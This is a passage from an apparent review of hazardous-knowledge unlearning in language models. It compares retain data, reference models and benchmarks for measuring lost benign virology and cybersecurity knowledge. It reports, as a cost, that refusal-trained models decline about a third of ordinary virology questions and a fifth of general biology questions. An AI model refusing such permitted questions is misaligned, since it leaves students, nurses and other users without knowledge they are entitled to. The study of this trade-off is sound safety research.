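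Neither corpus covers the fields that RMU damaged. The keyword filter presumably removed most papers on influenza or viral vectors, including harmless ones. The computing corpus covers general programming, and none of its search terms are for defensive security. Li and colleagues give "Ransomware is a type of malware" as an example of knowledge that unlearning should preserve, but a search for "databases" is unlikely to return text that contains it.

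The search terms for the cybersecurity forget data include several techniques that defenders use every day, such as fuzzing (feeding a program odd inputs until it fails), network sniffing (capturing traffic) and dynamic analysis (watching a program as it runs). A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and Li and colleagues kept those that scored 9 or more. A guide to catching intruders with the same tools would probably have ended up in neither the forget corpus nor the retain corpus.

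A measurement by Li and colleagues suggests that these corpora wouldn't have preserved the model's virology knowledge. While unlearning Yi-34B with Wikitext as the retain data, they tracked the size of its activations on three kinds of text. On the forget data, the activations grew sharply after about 200 steps. On the two subject retain corpora, they stayed close to the base model's, even though RMU never trained on that text. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that RMU preserves benign knowledge, but the same unlearned model did no better than chance in virology.

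RMU evidently had little effect on most of the text in those corpora, so adding them to the retain data would mainly protect knowledge that was at little risk. The measurement isn't conclusive, because an activation can change direction without changing size. Still, it fits the small loss that RMU caused in college biology.

### What "matched" has to mean

To protect adjacent knowledge, retain data has to cover the text that the forget loss disturbs. Which text is disturbed depends more on the words and concepts it shares with the hazardous data than on its academic field. For virology, the retain data needs textbook chapters on how viruses replicate, vaccine leaflets and clinical guidelines, with the pathogens' names left in. A keyword filter that deletes every document mentioning a dangerous pathogen removes this material. For security, the retain data needs patching advice, annotated logs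 and incident reports that name the exploits involved.

Matched retain data must also leave out whatever the developer wants the model to forget, and these two requirements conflict where hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap. A gene therapy review that explains viral vectors is ordinary medicine, but it may contain answers to some of WMDP's questions about them. If the developer includes the review, the model keeps some of the targeted knowledge, but leaving it out may make the model lose some medical knowledge.

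Retain data matched only by subject may also fail to prevent the breakdowns that hazardous context causes, because a virology textbook seldom puts the name of a virus next to a question about algebra or accounting. To cover that case, the retain data would need prompts that mix hazardous terms with unrelated questions, like the mixed prompts that helped Jeung and colleagues separate remembered authors from forgotten ones.

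### Teaching the lost answers back

Ko and colleagues tried the most direct kind of matching by training on the questions an unlearned model had failed. They used LLMU with 50 harmful examples, not WMDP, so the results apply only loosely to biology and cybersecurity.

In their first experiment, they unlearned the model and then fine-tuned it on the holes they had found, without a forget loss. One version used ordinary gradient descent, and the other minimised KL divergence (a measure of how far two models' predictions differ), presumably between the damaged model and the base model. The table's harm score is the share of replies on the forget examples that a language model classified as harmful. The other columns are average grades out of 10.

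| Model | Harm score | Adjacent questions | Holes used for retraining | Newly found holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After LLMU | 0.00 | 3.45 | – | 1.13 |
| Retrained with gradient descent | 0.10 | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Retrained with KL divergence | 0.90 | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

With 50 forget examples, a harm score of 0.10 means 5 harmful replies and 0.90 means 45. The KL version mostly undid the unlearning, because matching the base model's predictions on a few hundred benign questions was enough to bring back the base model's harmful answers too.

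The gradient descent result is more encouraging than Ko and colleagues' summary, which stresses the trade-off. The adjacent grade recovered to 7.49, compared with 7.26 for the base model, while only 5 harmful replies came back. Longer training didn't bring back more, and the harm score fell from 0.12 after 600 steps to 0.10 after 800 and 0.08 after 1,000. However, the model was trained on the same adjacent questions used to test it, so 7.49 overstates how much ordinary knowledge it recovered.

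### Three rounds of adding holes

The first experiment repaired a model after unlearning. In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues instead changed the retain data used during unlearning. They first ran LLMU with 817 TruthfulQA questions as the retain data and searched the resulting model for holes. They then returned to unlearning with a new set of 817 questions, made up of 600 of the holes, 100 adjacent questions and 117 TruthfulQA questions. They searched the new model, added some of its holes to the retain data and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In each round they stopped training once the harm score reached zero, so any drawback of the matched data had to appear somewhere other than the harm score.

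| Retain data | Adjacent grade | Adjacent answers graded 1 | Grade on newly found holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 3.45 | 38.5% | 1.13 |
| Round 1 mixture | 6.15 | 8.1% | 1.14 |
| Round 2 mixture | 2.45 | 65.2% | 1.06 |
| Round 3 mixture | 4.66 | 27.6% | 1.09 |

The first two rows come close to a direct comparison of general and matched retain data under one method, and matched data does clearly better. The gain also seems to extend beyond the questions in the retain data, which left out 61 of the 161 adjacent questions. The published averages imply that the grade on those 61 rose from about 3.5 to 6.2, while the grade on the other 100 rose from 3.4 to 6.1. If the model had only memorised the retained answers, the grade on the 61 would have stayed near 3.5.

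But in round 2 the adjacent grade fell below where it started, even though the retain data still included the same 100 adjacent questions. The new holes may have pulled the model in a different direction, or the drop may be chance, since the grades of repeated LLMU runs differed by similar amounts in the check of the judge. If each round was a single run, neither the gain in round 1 nor the loss in round 2 is reliable.

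Ko and colleagues emphasise the last column and describe an "onion effect", in which each repair exposes new holes. The search did keep finding holes, but it selects only questions the model failed, so a grade close to 1 in every round doesn't show whether the holes were becoming rarer.

Ordinary adjacent questions improved a lot, but most of the 600 holes, the questions chosen for being the worst failures, did not recover even when the model trained on them. In round 1 the holes' average grade rose from 1.11 to 2.25, and 373 of them still scored below 2, compared with 538 before.

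### Making benign directions off limits

A retain loss only discourages damage, and a strong enough forget loss can outweigh it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) replaces the retain loss with a hard constraint built from matched benign questions. The questions come from ConceptGuard, a set of 2,595 pairs that each match a hazardous request with a harmless one from the same field. Ronchetti used 2,076 pairs for the method and kept 519 for testing.

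The method finds the directions in which the model's activations vary on benign questions, then forbids any weight change that would act along them:

1. Run the benign questions through the model and record the activation $h$ that enters a chosen layer at each of the $N$ tokens.
2. Compute $K = \frac{1}{N}\sum h h^{\top}$, which measures how much activation lies along each direction.
3. Take the strongest directions, enough to cover 95% of the total, as the columns of a matrix $V$.
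4. Build $P = I - VV^{\top}$, which deletes those directions from any activation.
5. During unlearning, use $\Delta W P$ in place of the ordinary weight change $\Delta W$.

If a benign activation lies entirely within the protected directions, it can be written as $h = Vc$ for some list of numbers $c$. Then $Ph = Vc - V(V^{\top}V)c = 0$, so the layer's output doesn't change. The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%, and it applies to a new benign question only if that question's activations resemble those of the calibration questions.

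Ronchetti argues that earlier methods of this type take their protected directions from general web text or broad instruction data, and so protect performance on trivia and common coding but not on benign questions close to the hazard. The experiments don't test that claim, since the control run has no protected directions and none of the four conditions takes them from general text.

The table gives cybersecurity results for the version that unlearns by gradient training, with scores in per cent before and after unlearning. The last column is the share of the 519 benign test requests that the model complied with.

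| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Benign requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100 → 100 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.6 → 99.8 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changed in three of the four models, so the matched data had little damage to prevent. The method did make Qwen3.5-4B refuse more often, reducing its compliance with the hazardous test requests from 22.5% to 3.9%.

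On Granite, the only model that unlearned much, the MMLU score fell by 20 points, nearly three-quarters of its margin above chance. Protecting the activations of matched questions evidently didn't protect general knowledge. A developer who replaces general retain data with matched data may therefore protect adjacent knowledge but lose general knowledge, so a mixture of the two seems safer.

The last column is weak evidence of preserved usefulness, because Ronchetti checks whether the model complies with a request but not whether its answer is right. Granite accepted 99.8% of benign requests after losing most of what MMLU measures. The acceptance rate also didn't fall in the control run on Qwen3.5-4B, which had no protected directions.

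Ronchetti's measurements of the protected directions are more useful. With 10 calibration questions, the directions needed to cover 95% of the activation took up 4.0% of the available dimensions on average. With 500 questions they took up 26.6%, and covering 99% took up 59%. Broader coverage of a benign field therefore leaves fewer dimensions for unlearning, but the protected share grows much more slowly than the number of questions. This suggests that matched data can be used without preventing forgetting, at least if the hazardous knowledge has directions of its own.

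### A method that keeps the knowledge

Token Inoculation, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), isn't unlearning, because it leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and trains the model to refuse. The paper is still relevant to the choice of retain data because Lee, Han and Yun used general retain data for biology and matched retain data for cybersecurity.

Training first continues on the WMDP forget data, with a special marker token in front of each sentence that a filter scores as hazardous. The model is then fine-tuned on hazardous questions to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before it and to refuse when the marker is absent. A company that serves the model never inserts the marker, so users get refusals.

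For biology, the retain data was Wikitext, ordinary chat, common-sense questions and school science. On Qwen2.5-14B, WMDP-Bio accuracy fell from 79.2% to 17.9% and MMLU virology from 53.6% to 48.2%. RMU left WMDP-Bio at 22.9% and virology at about 36%, a figure calculated from the paper's combined measure. The model therefore kept most of its virology accuracy without any retain text from the field. The forget documents may have helped, because the model also trained on their unmarked sentences as normal text, and many of those are harmless virology.

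Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions without answer options, one run per method. A language model judged the replies.

| Model | WMDP-Bio correct | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

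Token Inoculation leads on virology, but it beat RMU by only 8 of 166 questions, which could easily be chance. It also refuses nearly a third of ordinary virology questions. Since its accuracy fell by only 5 points, the base model presumably got most of those wrong anyway, but a student who asked them would still get a refusal.

Performance on general biology fell more when Lee and colleagues tested the model in its chat format, as a company would serve it. Accuracy on MMLU's biology questions fell from 89.6% to 66.4%, and the model refused 20.4% of them. In the same test, accuracy on MMLU's subjects outside science and technology rose from 79.4% to 89.2%, so an average over all MMLU subjects would hide much of the loss in biology.

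For cybersecurity, they added matched data because they expected the model to refuse too many benign security questions without it. The continued training included 4,173 cybersecurity documents, combining Li and colleagues' computing corpus with the forget documents in which the filter had marked nothing. The fine-tuning included 1,500 questions on defensive security and 1,479 other questions from the same retain material. This data comes closer to matching the hazardous domain than the computing corpus alone, because it explicitly includes defensive security.

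The results appear only as a plot, in which Token Inoculation keeps more accuracy on MMLU computer security than RMU and the other methods do at the same level of hazardous accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't run Token Inoculation without the matched data, and it is unclear whether the other methods also used that data. The effect of the matched data therefore can't be separated from that of the marker.

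### Benign text in the forget data

A model can also lose adjacent knowledge because the forget data contains it. Training on retain data then has to counteract a loss applied to text containing that same knowledge. Lee and colleagues reproduce one complete document from the biology forget corpus, a paper on inherited immune disorders and the Epstein-Barr virus. It explains that most people carry the virus without symptoms and that infection in teenagers often causes fever and a sore throat. RMU applies the same forget loss to this paper as to one on making a virus more transmissible.

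Their filters marked 7 of the document's 18 sentences, 40.5% of the sentences in the biology corpus and 34.9% in the cybersecurity corpus. These are poor estimates of how much of the text is hazardous, and probably too high. The biology filter scores a sentence by whether its wording is closer to laboratory methods ("plasmid", "CRISPR") or to clinical medicine ("patient", "symptom"). One marked sentence only lists the immune cells that control the infection. The cybersecurity filter treats ordinary programming commands such as "printf" as signs of practical hacking.

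The cybersecurity documents give a rougher but simpler measure. Ronchetti reports that this forget corpus has 1,000 passages, and Lee and colleagues found a marked sentence in 849 documents. If they started from the full corpus, about 150 passages that RMU treats as hazardous contain no sentence that even this generous filter marked.

Ko and colleagues ran into the same problem in a different way. They filtered out questions that the forget data could help answer, which left 161 of the 200 questions based on the 50 harmful examples but only about a tenth of those based on the PubMed forget text. They suggest that the PubMed papers contain a lot of benign text. That is likely, but they didn't measure it, and part of the gap could arise because they used four times as many passages from PubMed, which gave each question more chances to match one.

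In cybersecurity, the forget data is also only loosely related to the test, as the keyword comparison in *SHRED* showed. A developer may have to unlearn more forcefully to get a low score on WMDP-Cyber, and this further degrades the model's knowledge of whatever the forget data covers, including ordinary security tools. Retain data therefore has to match the forget data the developer uses, and the topics of WMDP are only a rough guide to what that data covers.

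Sorting the forget data may protect adjacent knowledge at least as well as adding retain data. Lee and colleagues varied how much of the biology corpus their filter marked. Marking 86% of the sentences lowered virology accuracy, while marking only 25% left accuracy on hazardous questions higher. Their combined score for safety and virology peaked at 0.831 with 40.5% marked, up from 0.701 with none marked. Those runs trained a model to refuse, so they are only indirect evidence about unlearning. To test the idea directly, a developer could run RMU on the marked sentences alone, move the unmarked ones into the retain data and retune $\alpha$.

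## Which lost knowledge counts as lost usefulness, and compared with what?

Interpreting a test score, like sorting text into hazardous and harmless, requires a decision about what a model should know. For example, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's virology accuracy to the level of guessing. Whether that is damage or success depends on whether the developer wanted the model to keep its knowledge of virology.

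The size of any loss also depends on the reference model, the one the evaluator compares with the unlearned model. Most studies use the base model, so every lost fact counts as damage from unlearning, including facts that a model could hardly have learned without the hazardous text.

### Where the WMDP paper draws the line

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge and give a few examples, but no rule for telling the levels apart. In biology, the lowest level, which unlearning should keep, includes the fact that mitochondria power the cell. The middle level, which it should remove, includes reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses in the laboratory). The highest level includes a recipe for smallpox.

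When Li and colleagues write that RMU "unlearns too much", they treat introductory virology and computer security as knowledge to keep. But they illustrate their levels of knowledge with only a few examples, and textbook virology falls somewhere between two of them, mitochondria and reverse genetics. They give no rule for where introductory virology ends and expert virology begins.

They chose questions for the middle level partly based on who benefits from the knowledge. They mostly chose offensive topics, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could hurt legitimate users. They included viral vectors despite the medical benefits, reasoning that the general public gains little from knowing about them. A student of gene therapy would probably disagree and count losing that knowledge as damage.

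The line between hazardous and useful knowledge is even less clear in chemistry. Of the 408 WMDP chemistry questions, 127 test general knowledge, which Li and colleagues define as fundamental science about the dangerous materials. Although RMU did not target chemistry, Yi-34B's chemistry score fell from 58.6% to 55.4% after unlearning, or about 13 questions. The drop could be chance, but if it is real, it is both a small safety gain and a small loss of ordinary chemistry.

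### Virology on both sides of the line

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, counted MMLU virology as knowledge to remove in one experiment and as knowledge to keep in another. In the first, they tried to make a model forget all of biology, using Wikipedia articles on biology as the forget data and on history, physics and philosophy as the retain data. They measured forgetting on ten MMLU subjects, including virology, nutrition and professional medicine, and general ability on the other 47. In the second, they unlearned the WMDP topics and measured general ability on all of MMLU, including those ten subjects.

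Each choice makes sense for its task, but together they make the results hard to compare. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3-8B in the biology experiment. The last column is a weighted average of the other two, and for the base model it matches the 65.1% that Doshi and Stickland report for full MMLU.

| Model | Ten biology subjects | Other 47 subjects | All 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
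| Base | 69.6 | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| LLMU | 11.7 | 60.7 | 52.1 |
| RMU | 13.6 | 54.6 | 47.4 |

LLMU lowers the model's general ability by 3.4 points when biology is left out of the average and by 13.0 when it is included. In the WMDP experiment, LLMU lowered the same model's MMLU score by 13.9 points, from 65.1 to 51.2, which Doshi and Stickland describe as a significant degradation. That loss is about four times the 3.4-point loss, but nearly all of the difference comes from which subjects each average includes. The two unlearned models may still have lost ability in different subjects, which the overall scores don't show.

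In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on data from which they had filtered hazardous biology. To test relevant but benign biology, they used MMLU's high school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap too much with WMDP's topics, so virology counted as neither hazardous nor benign knowledge.

Ko and colleagues don't count a loss as a knowledge hole if the question could be answered from the forget data, whatever the question's subject. The forget data contains a lot of ordinary medicine, so they don't count the loss of some facts that Li and colleagues would protect under their lowest level.

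| Study | What the model should lose | How the study treats virology |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Knowledge to keep |
| Doshi and Stickland, biology | All biology | Knowledge to remove |
| Doshi and Stickland, WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Knowledge to keep, within the MMLU average |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Left out of the benign tests |
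| Ko and colleagues | Whatever the forget data covers | Depends on the question |

The same collapse in virology performance would therefore count as a fault in Li and colleagues' results and a success in Doshi and Stickland's biology experiment, and it would not show up in O'Brien and colleagues' benign tests.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts the data into three groups before any unlearning: knowledge whose loss is intended, knowledge from the same domain whose loss is damage, and knowledge from unrelated domains. It aims to predict the damage from features of the forget data, the test data and the relation between them. Sorting the questions in advance also prevents a developer from reclassifying a loss as intended after seeing the scores.

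### SUITE: a line around 25 facts

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". Developers can list the facts they want removed but not everything else the model knows, so unlearning spreads until some retain example stops it.

Their dataset, SUITE, marks the boundary in detail for four topics about public events and people. One is the Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart in 1986. The target is 25 facts, and SUITE asks about each in three ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it concerns. An indirect question leaves out the name and refers to "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails all three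 versions of the question.

The questions that test knowledge the model should keep fall into 16 tiers. The closest tier is about the shuttle itself, for example the year of its first flight, and the furthest are about other accidents and space missions. Separate questions reuse the wording of the forget questions (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or their vocabulary (the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Mariana Trench).

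Peleg and colleagues first made Llama-3.2-3B unlearn the disaster using a coarser training set, containing only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. They then tested the models on SUITE. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Target facts known, direct questions | Target facts known, any question | The shuttle itself | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Shared vocabulary | General knowledge |
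|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 92 | 100 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 58 | 85 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 70 | 87 |

On a coarser test that matched the training set, RMU looked excellent. The model answered 4% of the direct questions about the disaster, and its score on what it should retain slipped only from 27.7 to 26.1. SUITE shows failures on both sides of the boundary. Every one of the 25 facts still came out under some question, while the model lost everything it had known about the shuttle apart from the disaster. (The shuttle scores move in steps of 4 points, which suggests 25 questions, so the loss is probably from 11 right answers to none.)

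JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, also erased all knowledge of the shuttle when trained on the coarser set. When they trained with SUITE's more detailed retain questions, the model forgot all 25 facts and averaged 50.5% on everything it should keep, compared with 51.1% for the base model. The more detailed questions also raised GradDiff's average from 23.8% to 45.2% and RMU's from 46.9% to 49.8%, but with RMU all 25 facts still leaked.

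These results support the argument that a method can stay within a boundary only if its training data marks that boundary. They are less informative about RMU on biology, because RMU was designed to remove a whole field using a large corpus, and here it had to remove 25 facts from a small model. The comparison also covers only one topic, and Peleg and colleagues designed both the test and the best method.

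SUITE's boundary is also much easier to draw than one in virology. The year of the shuttle's first flight is plainly not a fact about the disaster, but it is harder to decide whether the way influenza binds to human cells is a fact about influenza or about making it more transmissible. RippleBench doesn't help with this, because it orders topics by distance from the hazard without marking which ones the model should still know.

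### ConceptGuard: a line between two uses

An evaluator can also draw the line between harmful and legitimate uses of the same knowledge. Chemical synthesis, for example, is dangerous in some settings and necessary in teaching and industry. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 pairs of examples on 68 such dual-use concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Ronchetti's benign questions came from a slightly larger version of this set.

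Each pair has a harmful request with a harmful answer written by GPT-3.5, and a benign request about the same concept with an answer written by GPT-5. Kale and Harris trained models on both halves and then tried to unlearn the harmful one. Another language model graded the replies for harmfulness and for helpfulness. The difference between the average grades is the contextual separation:

$$\text{Separation} = \text{Help} - \text{Harm}$$

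They also trained one model on only the benign half and another on the benign half plus refusals to the harmful requests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent here works the same way as GradDiff, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO.

| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without either half | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
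| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Benign half plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

RMU separates the two uses better than the other unlearning methods in the table, but only half as well as the model that was never trained on the harmful half. Training the model to refuse also beat all of the unlearning methods. This is unsurprising because when the same facts support both uses, deleting them harms both, while a refusal can depend on the request. However, the refusal-trained model had extra supervision, and its test requests resembled its training data. Kale and Harris also did not try to jailbreak it, and resisting jailbreaks is the main reason for unlearning.

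Separation also depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Llama, all four methods tested separated the uses of encryption well and those of automation badly. On the small Qwen model, automation was among the best-separated concepts for three of the four methods.

The pairs leave out concepts that Kale and Harris consider inherently malicious, such as explicit bioterrorism, so the results concern fraud and disinformation more than weapons. The paper is also inconsistent on whether each score averages three runs or comes from a single run.

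### Base model or a model that never learned?

ConceptGuard is useful here mainly because of the model trained on the benign half only. It shows what a model is like when the hazardous material was never there. Let $U$ be a model's score on benign questions. The loss relative to the base model splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{unlearned}} = \left(U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{never}}\right) + \left(U_{\text{never}} - U_{\text{unlearned}}\right)$$

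The term $U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{never}}$ is the benign ability that any model would lack without the hazardous material, so it should not count against an unlearning method. The term $U_{\text{never}} - U_{\text{unlearned}}$ is the damage that the method adds.

In Kale and Harris's experiment, the base model in this sense is the one trained on both halves. On Llama, RMU's helpfulness grade is 0.52 and the base model's is 0.59, an apparent loss of 0.07. But the model that never saw the harmful half scores 0.67. The equation becomes 0.07 = −0.08 + 0.15, so the damage from RMU is about twice the apparent loss. The smallest Qwen model shows the same pattern, with an apparent loss of 0.04 and a loss of 0.16 relative to the model never trained on the harmful half.

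In those runs, models were more helpful without the harmful half. One explanation is that training on harmful answers made some of the benign ones worse. In virology, removal could easily have the opposite effect. A paper on making a virus more transmissible also explains how the virus enters cells, and a model that never read such papers would probably know somewhat less ordinary virology.

If a version of Zephyr-7B trained without the hazardous text scored 45% on MMLU virology (an invented figure), then 7.4 of the 26.5 points that RMU removed would be due to not having that text, and RMU itself would have caused the other 19.1. Li and colleagues compare RMU only with the base model, so nobody can calculate the actual split from their results.

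### What filtered models show about nearby biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained such models at a useful size, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget data. In the main training phase, they removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, they used a weaker filter that sent documents with the terms to a second classifier, which could let them through.

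O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, and that their knowledge of WMDP biology stayed low even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forget data. They conclude that filtering caused no apparent loss in abilities outside biology. That conclusion doesn't extend to neighbouring fields, and they excluded virology from their benign tests, so their results don't show how much textbook virology a model keeps when it never sees the hazardous papers.

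The filtered models would also be an imperfect reference, because the filter, whose list of terms includes "pathogen", removes a lot of harmless text. In the last phase of training, the strict filter removed 9.36% of documents, and the version with the second classifier removed 4.96%. The classifier kept nearly half of what the strict filter rejected. A strictly filtered model lacks those documents too, so comparing an unlearned model with it would miss some avoidable damage. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward filtering too much, and they adopt WMDP's definition of the hazard rather than drawing their own boundary.

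The models are also weak at biology. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 63.7% for Zephyr-7B, so it may have little virology knowledge to lose. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered and unfiltered models, and a fairly small experiment could apply RMU to the unfiltered model, then test the result and the filtered model on the MMLU virology questions.

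A filtered model that never learned the hazardous material could still score well above 25% on questions about it, the score evaluators usually take as the sign that a model no longer has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, and a model that is good at taking tests could use shortcuts like this.

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 31.2%. It may be doing worse than an ignorant model would because it can no longer process the question. O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar difference. Even after they dropped the questions that models could guess from the options alone, their filtered models scored higher on multiple choice than models treated with circuit breaking, which redirects activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. The filtered models scored slightly lower when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the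 others.

Doshi and Stickland went further by choosing unlearned models with accuracy below 20%. Scores that low are possible because the models often gave no valid answer, which counts as wrong. Selecting for such scores favours models that fail to give valid answers on the topic, and these models are likely to fail on harmless questions about it too.

Filtered and unlearned models also respond differently to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikitext, and the models' hazardous knowledge didn't improve. Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models regained almost all of their lost accuracy after training on ordinary web text. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the ten biology subjects had fallen from 64.6% to 9.7% after RMU, and it recovered to 59.9%. On WMDP biology it recovered from 14.6% to 65.7%.

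Most of the benign biology knowledge was evidently still in the model, but that doesn't help someone who uses the model without further training. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own documents may recover much of the lost usefulness, but it will probably recover the hazardous knowledge too.

### Can a model rebuild the hazard from harmless pieces?

All these comparisons assume that a developer can separate hazardous knowledge from the rest. The strongest reason to doubt this is that a capable model might work out the hazardous knowledge from pieces that are harmless on their own. If so, the textbook virology that remains after unlearning is part of the hazard, and a developer who wants a safe model has to remove some of it on purpose.

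WMDP's design relies on the same idea in reverse. Li and colleagues note that a cyberweapon needs several components, such as a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and expect that removing knowledge of these components will reduce the danger. The size of the reduction depends on how well the model reasons, since a weak model may need the recipe, while a stronger one may need only the underlying chemistry and biology.

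Zephyr-7B's low score on the 122 private questions after unlearning doesn't rule this out. The questions were multiple choice, and a small model from 2023 is not a good test of whether a stronger one could reason its way back to a removed fact. SUITE's indirect questions are closer to such a test. When Peleg and colleagues trained RMU on the coarser set, the model revealed 4% of the facts with direct questions and 80% when they added indirect ones. Most of those questions probably need only a step or two of inference, which is far simpler than designing a weapon.

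On the other hand, without a limit, the argument would justify removing almost all of chemistry, since almost all of it contributes something to chemical weapons. A model without chemistry would be of little use to anyone. The number of missing steps and the difficulty of each one both matter. Removing the middle level is worthwhile if it turns a lookup into a difficult research problem, even though a sufficiently capable model could still solve it.

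Under this argument, the line between intended and collateral loss may move as models improve. A developer might reasonably treat the loss of reverse genetics as intended in one model, and the loss of both reverse genetics and some textbook virology as intended in a stronger one. The two models' virology scores would then measure different things.

### Serving the base model to vetted specialists

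Li and colleagues propose giving vetted specialists the base model to make up for the loss of dual-use knowledge. They cite OpenAI, which let testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails for experiments on biological misuse. The developer would have to verify customers' identities and intentions, much as banks do.

Giving approved users access to the base model answers much of the objection for them. A vaccine researcher with that access loses nothing, however badly the unlearned model does on virology or on prompts that mention a pathogen. This access also makes a broad definition of the hazard easier to defend, because knowledge of viral vectors can be removed from the public model if gene therapists can still use the base model.

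Vetted access does little for people who need the knowledge but aren't specialists. RMU damaged models' knowledge of introductory virology, and introductory questions come mostly from students, nurses, teachers and worried parents. Few of them would apply for special access, and most would have no professional standing to show if they did. The same is true of someone who runs a small company's network and wants to know how to respond to ransomware. Vetting therefore works better for expert knowledge, which was removed on purpose, than for the ordinary knowledge next to it, which was lost unintentionally.

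Approving users also requires judging their intentions, which is harder than verifying their identities, and a stolen account would give an attacker everything that unlearning removed. The arrangement works only if the developer controls access. Publishing the base model's weights would release the hazardous knowledge to everyone, while publishing only the unlearned model's weights would leave specialists with the same losses as everyone else unless the company also hosts the base model.

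O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement for models that never learned the hazardous material. The developer serves one filtered model to everyone and connects it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. This looks feasible, because their filtered models answered hazardous biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. It would probably fail with a model treated with circuit breaking, which did badly on the same questions even when the prompt contained the answer. It seems likely to fail with RMU too, since passages from the database would be full of the terms that make an RMU model break down.

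## What must a valid measure of preserved usefulness include?

Once a developer has decided what the model should still know and which reference model to compare it with, a retain test should support the claim that the unlearned model is worse than the reference on named benign tasks by no more than a stated margin. For example, the claim might be that when hospital laboratory staff ask about routine tests for viruses, the unlearned model's rate of correct answers is at most 5 percentage points lower than the base model's.

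"MMLU fell by one point" is a much weaker statement because it names no task and leaves readers to guess whether one point is small. The developer also has to choose the margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss, before seeing any results, because after a 4-point fall a 5-point margin will look reasonable. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory to run, performs as well as the original. None gave a numerical margin in advance. The sample is small and compression isn't unlearning, but claims that unlearning preserves usefulness have the same form.

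### Construct validity

Researchers who build psychological tests call the general problem construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as how far a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark articles, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough because the review stops at 2024 and reviewers agreed only moderately when two coded the same article.

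Preserved usefulness concerns a change in one model, whereas most benchmarks rank different models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of the same ability.

MMLU seems a safe stand-in for other measures partly because, among models trained in the usual way, a better model tends to be better at everything. Its overall score is therefore probably a fair guide to a model's ability in virology. That no longer holds after unlearning, which deliberately removes some abilities while preserving the rest. After RMU, Zephyr-7B has almost the same MMLU score as before but scores near chance on virology questions.

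Evidence that a test works on ordinary models doesn't show that it works on unlearned ones. A simple check is to run a proposed retain test on a model with known damage, such as the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and on a copy of the base model after a little harmless fine-tuning. If the two models score about the same, the test doesn't detect the damage.

### Named users and tasks

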